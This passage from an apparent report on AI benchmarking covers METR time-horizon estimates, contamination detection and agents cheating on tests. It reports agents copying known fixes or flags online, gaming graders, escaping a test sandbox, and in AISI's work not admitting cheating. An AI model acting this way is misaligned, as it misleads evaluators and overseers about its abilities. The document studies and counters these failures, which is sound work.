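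Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests why the GPT-4 estimates moved so far. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, the range that contains both GPT-4 versions' horizons. If a 4-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as an 8-minute one, a slightly lower success rate can halve the horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

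The new suite also changed the measured speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the leading horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That means about 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes it as 20% faster progress, which is about how much the doubling time shrank. At the new rate, the horizon would grow about 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. The two trends use somewhat different sets of models, and the new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error.

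Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-scoring them, so the old and new trend lines start from the same three points.

Comparisons between firms can mislead if a reader mixes results from the two suites. On the old suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes and OpenAI's o3 had 94. The January release gave a new estimate of 121 minutes for o3 but none for Grok 4. Anyone who used the latest number for each model would have put o3 ahead, although Grok 4 led on the only suite with results for both. Neither lead means much, since the margins of error are far wider than either gap.

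### Longer tasks and the cost of human times

The enlarged suite soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

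METR published results from a later task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation for its staff to judge. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

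In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One of the main researchers behind the original study wrote for METR that building tasks and timing people on them were both "super expensive", and that the team had done the least work it could to get a robust result.

METR typically had about four people attempt each task, so timing an eight-hour task takes 32 hours of skilled work, and timing all 31 long tasks would take about 1,000 hours. A week-long task needs 160 hours. If METR replaced a sixth of a 228-task suite every month, as LiveBench plans to do with its questions, it would need 38 new tasks a month. If each task were a week long, timing them would keep about 38 experts busy full time. Failed attempts would add to this, because METR uses only the times of people who succeeded.

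Re-scoring old models takes time too. METR normally runs each model six times on every task, has people review suspected reward hacks, and repeats runs when the infrastructure or a task breaks. It says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

Estimated human times are cheaper but less certain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by about as much as people differ from one another. Such an error would shift the horizons of every firm's models by a similar factor and would not change their order. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

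An error confined to the long tasks would matter more. METR estimates how long most of those tasks take people, and these estimates mainly affect the newest models' results. If the estimates are too high, recent models will look too far ahead of older ones, and METR will overstate how fast AI is improving. METR may also have biased the times for its harder tasks by giving them to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR to release the data needed to check.

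## Delayed publication and answers found during the test

ErnestScribbler's request to METR raises a problem that every tester has. Outsiders can check a result only if the tester publishes enough about it, but whatever the tester publishes can enter the training data of later models. METR could release its individual human times at little risk, since a list of times reveals almost nothing about how to do the tasks. Other material reveals more:

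| Published material | What outsiders can do with it | What later models may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Compare models | Almost nothing |
| Method and settings | Judge whether the comparison was fair | The kind of task, which helps a developer write practice material |
| Sample questions | See what the test is like | Those questions and their style |
| All the questions | Look for errors and unclear wording | The questions, and the answers too once someone solves them and posts the results |
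| Solutions | Check the answer key | The answers |
| Transcripts | See how a model reached its answer | Most of the questions and many correct solutions |

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a task, along with whatever its tools returned.

### Ways to publish with less exposure

A tester can publish questions after retiring them. *LiveBench* delays releasing the questions from its latest update. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace-style tasks, describes a similar plan for future versions of its leaderboard, with lasting records of retired tasks.

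When a tester delays publishing its questions, outsiders cannot check a score while people are using it to choose between models. By the time the questions are published, developers may have replaced the models. Releasing questions later also restricts how the tester can link old and new sets. A tester that links them through shared questions has to keep those questions unpublished, but one that links them by running old models on new questions can release every question it has retired.

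Releasing the questions without their solutions lets outsiders see what is being tested and spot ambiguities. Withholding the solutions protects the test only until someone works them out, as with the 50 FrontierMath problems. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that test builders share solutions only on request, so that other testers can still recognise when a model has taken a shortcut.

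*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends encrypting test files and publishing the key beside them, for example in a password-protected archive. Anyone who wants the questions can open it, but a program that gathers web text for training will normally pick up only scrambled characters. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids redistributing the files unencrypted, and asks dataset sites not to display test data in their online viewers. These measures take little effort and protect against accidental training on the test, but they don't stop a developer who wants the questions, and an AI agent that can browse the web and run code may be able to open the archive as easily as a person.

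The weakest option is to publish the questions openly and ask developers not to train on them. The file often includes a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find it and filter it out, but copies pasted elsewhere may lose the marker. The request can also make a comparison less fair, because a developer that honours it gives up an advantage that a less careful rival keeps.

Contributors can leak a test before its first use, so some testers set rules for them as well. *Bounty*, a call for difficult agent tasks, told contributors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and to turn off their ChatGPT history while developing a task.

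### Models that find the answer during the test

These precautions mostly aim to keep a test out of training data, but a model can also look up solutions during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the defences it defeats, and solution lookup defeats every defence that concerns training. Even a model that finished training before anyone wrote the test can find an answer online or in a file left in its working environment.

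Keeping the questions private doesn't always help. Many coding tests use bugs that a project's programmers have already fixed, so the answer is in the project's public code even if the tester never publishes the task.

Whether a model looks up answers also depends on what access it has in a particular run and how it uses that access. Two testers could therefore give the same model the same questions and get a sound score in one run but an inflated score in the other. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers can't certify that it is free of this problem, and that testers have to certify each run.

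On ordinary question-and-answer tests, finding answers during the test often has a small measured effect on scores. In a study by the company Scale AI, agents found the answers to about 3% of questions. CAISI's *Background* reports that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test datasets, reduced performance in the study by about 15%. *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*, which quotes the study, reports that this drop applied only to the contaminated questions, so the effect on a whole test would be less than half a percentage point.

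Older tests are more exposed because people have had longer to copy them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-searching agent on six sets of medical questions. The agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, from 2022, but about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025.

Wang and colleagues say lookup inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where its searches found no pages related to the test (20.8%). Those 77 questions may be harder, which could explain some of the difference. The detector found the agent reading an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points to its score.

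### CAISI's search of its own records

In November 2025, CAISI published Hamin and Edelman's account of cheating in its own tests of AI agents. They count a solution as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what the tester wants to measure and how the task works, regardless of the model's intentions. They separate "solution contamination", their term for solution lookup, from "grader gaming", a form of reward hacking.

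CAISI found that models had looked up answers on two tests. One of them, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the solver has to obtain a secret string called a flag. Competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of these challenges. CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded by finding a flag or walkthrough online, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for any other model. CAISI also discovered that someone had accidentally left a Cybench solution string in a configuration file and that agents had found it there, but it doesn't say how often.

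The other test was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real bugs from open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so agents could install the software they needed. In 498 tasks, o3 twice found a newer version of the code and used it to write a successful fix. Other users of the test had reported that the project history supplied with the tasks contained later changes, including the fixes. CAISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at some later changes, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

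| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of runs solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution lookup | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution lookup | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are averages over all the models, but the cases were unevenly distributed among them. On SWE-bench Verified, both lookups were by o3, so they raised only its score, by 0.4 points. On Cybench, three extra successes would add 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if it had attempted each of the 40 tasks once. The real effect may be smaller, because CAISI ran some models several times and doesn't say how many times it ran GPT-5.

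CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites. It also recommends deleting leftover histories and files that contain solutions.

CAISI's instructions were partly at fault because they did not include a rule against looking up Cybench flags. CAISI has added that rule and removed an overly broad one for CVE-Bench, which had forbidden research that a human expert would normally do. Unclear rules can distort a comparison, because a model that interprets them strictly will score lower than an equally able one that interprets them loosely.

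CAISI also asks test builders to specify what access a model should have. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

### Cursor's comparison of open and restricted runs

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that test as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. But the fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also online, and newer models looked them up far more often than CAISI had found.

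Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. An AI reviewer read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and less often from the project history.

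Cursor then repeated the test with the history removed and internet access blocked, except for approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell less than one point.

The 14-point loss is consistent with 63% of the successes coming from lookup, because the model could have solved many of those tasks anyway. At that rate, the model looked up the answer and passed on about 55% of all tasks. The formula for memorised questions gives a bonus of *c*(1 − *p*), which is about 15 points with *c* = 0.55 and *p* = 0.73, the score in the restricted run.

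Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with a leading model that they do not name. It had copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had accounted for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test.

Cursor also ran more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages. The table shows each model at its highest listed reasoning setting.

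| Model | Open run | Restricted run | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 stays first, but its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from about 12 points to 7. Composer drops from third place to last, behind three models it had beaten. Equal access therefore did not make the comparison fair, because the models used it differently.

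Some of each loss may be unrelated to looking up answers, because the restrictions also kept models from reading documentation online and consulting a project's earlier history, as a programmer might. The restrictions also may not have blocked every answer, since a newer package of the same software can contain the fix. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, and that models tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but the largest loss it reported on SWE-Bench Pro was for its own model, which makes the result more credible.

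### Why some models look up more answers

Jain found that newer, more capable models looked up answers more, although OpenAI's models didn't show the same increase. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and the methods varied widely between models. AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence.

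Training could produce the habit directly. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests on old bugs. If the environment still contains the fix, the agent earns the reward by finding it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports this in an experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, and says MiMo's developers removed the later code history from their own training environments. A firm that overlooks the problem could train a model to be better at finding answers, and that model would gain most on tests that also leave the fixes in the environment.

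The coding-model developer Poolside noticed the problem when its model suddenly rose to the top of the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard without improving on other tests. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to project history left in the test environment. Removing the history was easy, but further checks found other shortcuts, including some that no change to the benchmark could prevent. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two of Poolside's models, says all four agent benchmarks Poolside used let models look up answers in some way. Poolside corrected the environments and offered the corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also searched its runs for remaining cases and found no significant cheating.

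### Realistic tools or a sealed environment

Cutting off outside connections is the safest way to keep models from looking up answers during a test, but programmers and hackers normally work online. CAISI saw agents use the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or consult a mathematical database. AISI left internet access on in one hacking evaluation because a capable human attacker would have it. Without it, the test might have understated the models' abilities.

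Wang and colleagues cite a result in which web access raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4% to 38.6%. If Grok found published answers online for only about 3% of the questions, as the agents in Scale AI's study did, most of that 13-point gain came from research that the test could reasonably allow. Blocking web access would prevent models from looking up answers, but the score would also no longer reflect their ability to do this research.

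Sealing the environment interferes less with coding tests, since the tester can install the necessary software in advance. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues let the agent's environment connect only to the AI model. They also apply the finished code changes to a fresh copy of the project before grading them, so nothing else the agent altered can affect the result. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks under these conditions.

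Writing new tasks is another solution. DeepSWE, a coding test from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI notes that nobody has added the solutions to the projects, so later versions of the code don't contain them. Agents also work without internet access. But original tasks cost more to produce than tasks based on old bug reports, and some questions still need the live internet.

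Where both abilities matter, a tester can run each model with and without internet access and publish both scores. The score without access is better for comparing what the models can work out alone, while the score with access is a better measure of what they can do in ordinary use, provided someone checks how they got their answers.

Isolating models during a test can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped the controlled environment of a hacking test (Fortune, 2026). Angulo and colleagues note that later accounts differ on whether the breach gave the models any answers.

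### Reading the transcripts

Testers therefore have to check what the models did. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several reviewer models each receive the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of known shortcuts with examples. Each rates its confidence in a detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case in the published counts. The counts are lower bounds because the reviewer models may have missed some cases.

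Other tests of automated review have been encouraging. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear-cut cases. Adding hidden checks of the code improved detection only slightly. AISI uses both automated review and human reading of transcripts for all its published capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

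Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the attempt too. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders repeat the review. The SWE-bench project hosts transcripts for entries on its leaderboard, so when users discovered the problem with project histories, they could check which results it had affected. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released the records of 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. In their own review, they had found agents searching Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers. They had also found that the software for one customer-service test leaked data to the agent, and they excluded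 those results.

Yang, Qin and Su (2026) later used nine of that leaderboard's configurations in an audit, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*. They assessed 27 possible routes for contamination and could not classify any as closed. They confirmed incidents in four configurations, but their results don't establish that any score was too high.

A tester with a private set can't publish all its transcripts, because they would give away the questions. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and describing how the tester reviewed the rest. The tester should then treat that subset as public.

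A tester who finds that a model looked up answers still has to correct the score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when they are rare, or automatically marking them as failures when they are common. For Opus 4.8, marking every looked-up success as a failure would cut its SWE-Bench Pro score from 87% to about 32%, far below the 73% it achieved when it had to work without the answers. Excluding those tasks would give about 71%, which is much closer, but this would mislead if the model had looked up answers mainly for the hardest tasks. Rerunning the test in a restricted environment is more reliable.

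Reviewers can detect a lookup only if it appears in the transcript. If a model goes straight to the right fix, they may not be able to tell whether it derived the fix or reproduced it from its training data.

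## Checking whether a model has seen the test

A tester has to examine the model as well as its transcript to tell whether it worked out an answer or remembered it. The available checks depend on access to the model and its training data. A developer can search its own training data, and anyone who holds a model's weights can measure the probability the model assigns to a given text. Users of a closed model usually see only its answers. A tester comparing several firms often has different access to each, so a check that shows one firm's model has seen the test may be impossible to run on a rival's.

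### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. A program splits each question into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and flags the question if enough of them also appear in the training data. The program flags questions that only share common phrases with the training data if *n* is too small, and it can miss a copy with one changed word if *n* is too large.

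These searches can flag a large share of a benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks when it evaluated GPT-3, and that Meta found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU when it evaluated Llama 2. But a reading test built on Wikipedia passages will match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions about those passages were never in it. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembers it or scores higher because of it.

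The search also misses many altered copies of test questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an experiment in which n-gram searches missed reworded test items that still inflated scores. Translated questions are even harder to find, since a French version of an English question shares few words with the original. A developer can search by meaning instead, but then has to decide how similar two questions must be before one counts as a copy. Two ordinary geometry problems may resemble each other without either being a copy.

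Outsiders can rarely run these searches, because few developers publish their training data. When a developer says it removed a test's questions before training, nobody else can repeat the search.

### Measuring how probable the model finds the text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can use these probabilities to calculate the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually appear. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so unusually low loss on a test's questions suggests that the model has seen them.

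A low loss on test questions can mean that the model has seen them or that they are easy to predict. School arithmetic problems follow a few familiar patterns, and a model may predict a new one almost as well as one it has seen. The tester therefore needs a comparison, such as the model's loss on new questions of the same kind.

A method called Min-K% Prob uses only the least probable tokens in a text. Memorised text usually contains fewer surprising words than unseen text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that Min-K% Prob and its successor detect exact copies well but are less reliable on reworded ones.

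Canary strings, the unique markers that some test makers put in their files, allow a cleaner comparison. The tester can measure the probability the model gives to the real marker and to, say, 999 random markers of the same length. A model that had never seen the real one would rank it first only one time in a thousand. If the model writes out the marker when asked, the tester doesn't need the probabilities, because a marker of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for a lucky guess to be plausible.

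A successful canary probe shows that the model trained on something containing the marker, but this could be a web page that discusses the marker and includes none of the questions. A failed probe is even weaker evidence about the questions. When a developer filters out every file with the marker, as OpenAI recommends, the probe will fail even if the model trained on copies of the test that had lost the marker.

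In 2023, Oren, Meister and colleagues devised a way to detect whether a model has seen a test by using the order of its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to it than to any other order. The tester joins the questions into one text in the published order, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and does the same for 99 random orders. If the model has not seen the test, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

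This is the strongest statistical evidence from any of the probability checks, because it requires no guess about how predictable the questions should be. But it does require the published order to be arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by topic, each one might make the next more predictable, and even an unexposed model could assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Test makers can prevent this by shuffling the questions before publication. *Excess Separability* points out that the check detects only exposure to the file as a whole. It misses questions that reached the model one at a time, in another format or in different words.

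Detection methods work less well on finished commercial-style models than on the simpler models academics often use to develop the methods. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing methods on models that had been further trained in several stages to follow instructions. They were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), which isn't reliable enough to certify a test as clean or to accuse a developer of training on it.

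Commercial services also often don't report probabilities for text that a user supplies, which rules out these checks for many leading models.

### Asking the model to recite

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. An exact completion suggests that the model memorized the question, but the first half may contain enough information to work out the second. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper on errors in these tests, cites work by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showing that language models can complete a text word for word without having been explicitly trained on it.

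OpenAI used a more persistent version of this check when it examined SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the known fix and the grading tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much the models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

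GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini could all reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact line of code that fixed one bug after seeing a fragment of the task description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini received only a task's ID and reproduced both the description and the fix.

These answers are hard to explain without exposure, but they don't show that anyone trained on the benchmark itself, because the fixes are part of popular open-source projects whose code models learn from anyway. The source makes little difference to the score, since a model that has memorized a fix has an advantage either way. The audit is less useful for comparing firms, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized.

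OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Defective tasks like this one, which testers would normally throw away, can therefore help detect contamination.

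### Four base models on 20 benchmarks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, avoids the main weakness of half-question tests by checking a model's output for benchmark questions that were not in the input. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one new question from the same benchmark. Testing software normally stops a model once it has answered. The researchers turned this off, let the model keep writing up to a set limit, and compared what it wrote with the rest of the benchmark.

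An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a single changed word disqualified a match. For the coding benchmarks, the model had to reproduce the full published solution, and a different working program didn't count.

The table gives the share of items that leaked from six of the 20 benchmarks.

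| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
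| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE often reproduced the questions in their published order. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. Oren and colleagues look for the same kind of evidence in the probabilities, but here anyone can read it in the output.

The WinoGrande results are a false alarm. The benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to say which of them gets the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence can easily write the other without having seen it, and all four models wrote the second sentence at about the same rate.

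The researchers found no matches on MATH-500, but this doesn't show that the training data was clean, because a model may have been trained on questions that it doesn't reproduce. The output limits also varied, from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA-Main, which left far less room for MMLU questions to appear. ERNIE's leak rates of 6.9% on MMLU and 34.6% on GPQA-Main therefore can't be compared directly.

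Strict matching can also miss a leak. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but has its own published solutions and more thorough grading. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% of the HumanEval+ solutions, so the strict rule treats almost all of the benchmark as clean.

### What marking leaked items wrong does to the ranking

As noted earlier, marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from first place to last, but it also removes credit for questions that a model could have solved unaided. The study's leak counts allow a different adjustment, which leaves the leaked items out and scores each model on the rest:

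| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

ERNIE stays first when the leaked items are left out, and falls to last place only when it loses credit for them. More than a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose come from the WinoGrande false alarm.

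The last column may still overstate ERNIE's performance. Some of the remaining items probably leaked without being detected, as HumanEval+ suggests, and only six HumanEval questions are left to judge it on. The ranking of the four models is unresolved, but ERNIE's developers clearly let far more test material into their training data than DeepSeek's or Tencent's did.

The exposure probably mattered most on GPQA-Main, where ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only about 50% of the others. Its overall score was 59%, compared with 51% for both DeepSeek and MiMo, but this lead disappears on the questions that didn't leak. Memorization had little room to raise scores on the easier GSM8K, where ERNIE scored about 92% on leaked questions and 86% on the rest, or on OpenBookQA, where it scored 99% and 97%.

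The 76% also shows that a model may recite a question with its answer in one run and get it wrong in another. The formula used earlier assumes that a model always answers memorised questions correctly, so it can overstate the bonus.

This method works best on base models, and the tester has to be able to turn off the usual stopping rules. The developers of most leading commercial models don't give outsiders that kind of access.

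### Altered tasks and hidden rules

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats two earlier studies of finished models that work as agents. One used MaxxBench, the altered coding tasks described in the opening section. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on the altered tasks than on the originals, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower. These drops are too similar to show that one developer tuned its model to the originals more than the other did. The repeat also included no model known to be unfamiliar with the original tasks. Such a model's drop would have shown how much harder the altered tasks are.

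The other study gives better evidence that a model had seen the test itself. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) examined how Kimi K3.1 Pro behaved on Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer and hidden tests grade the results. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

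The repeat used Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. An AI judge looked for hidden rules that weren't in the task's instructions or in anything the model had read while working. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions.

| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
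| When led to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task didn't specify the range of notes allowed for each voice, but K3.1 Pro listed ranges that exactly matched those in the hidden tests.

A model can guess some hidden rules, such as the ranges for the four voices, because music textbooks give typical ones. The AI judge may have counted lucky guesses as recall. But K3 faced the same tasks and the same judge, so its results give some idea of how often that happens. If K3 had no exposure, guesses and mistakes by the judge would explain about 6 of the 66 cases, but not 34. K3.1 Pro may also be better at guessing because it is more capable. The edited tasks help address this, because a model that was only guessing a sensible rule should drop it when the instructions say otherwise.

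### Contaminating models on purpose

In most studies, nobody outside the developer knows what was in the model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided this problem by training dozens of small models from scratch and adding a known number of copies of a test, between 0 and 3,162, to the training data. The test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

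Models that had seen up to about 10 copies of the test scored hardly better than models that had seen none, but scores jumped at about 100 copies. After even one copy, though, almost all the models had a lower loss on the test than the researchers estimated a model that had never seen it could reach with unlimited computing power. A probability check can therefore detect exposure that has had no visible effect on the score.

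The researchers then altered the problems, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers in the other. The benefit disappeared in both, however many copies the model had seen. This supports using altered items to check whether a model has memorised a test.

However, the largest model had 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest commercial models, and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination. A much larger model might recognise a reworded problem and recall its solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial model that does well on altered items is uncontaminated. The 100 copies also made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens the largest model trained on. A model trained on trillions of tokens would normally see a far smaller share, though larger models also memorise more easily.

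The effect of contamination also faded as training went on. When the researchers added more new text, the contaminated models' loss on the test rose, because the test made up a smaller share of their training data. Further training on MATH's official practice problems helped models that had been trained on few copies of the test but raised the loss of those trained on many. A leak early in training may therefore matter less than one near the end, and two developers whose training data included the same leaked file could gain different advantages.

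The size of the advantage also depended on the temperature the testers chose, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which helps it recite memorised text. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. The drop was largest for long solutions.

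Testers could use this as a check by running a model at both temperatures and looking for an unusually large drop in its score. Nobody has shown that this works on large commercial models, and a clean model may also do worse at high temperature. The result is still a reason for testers to use the same temperature for every firm's model where they can. Otherwise a leak could inflate one firm's score more than another's only because the temperatures differed.

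### Writing a fresh copy of the test

A tester can write new questions to the same specification instead of altering old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues created in 2024 as an unpublished counterpart to GSM8K. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that some model families, including Mistral, had up to 13% lower accuracy on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

If a replica matches the original test in difficulty, a lower score on the replica can be a sign of leaked questions or of training aimed too narrowly at the old ones. The tester needs only the model's answers, but can't use them to tell these two causes apart or to detect training that helps equally with any question of that kind. Matching the difficulty is also hard, as Recht and colleagues found when they rebuilt ImageNet.

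Comparing several models helps show why scores drop. If scores drop by 13% for Mistral's models but not at all for others of similar ability, harder questions are unlikely to be the cause.

### How large a public-private gap has to be

A tester that drew its published and private questions at random from one pool doesn't need a replica of the test. It can compare a model's scores on the two sets. The main difficulty is that the scores may differ by chance.

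Suppose a test has 250 public and 50 private items, and a clean model can solve about 40% of either. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap stands out from chance only if it is about twice the standard error, which here means about 15 points.

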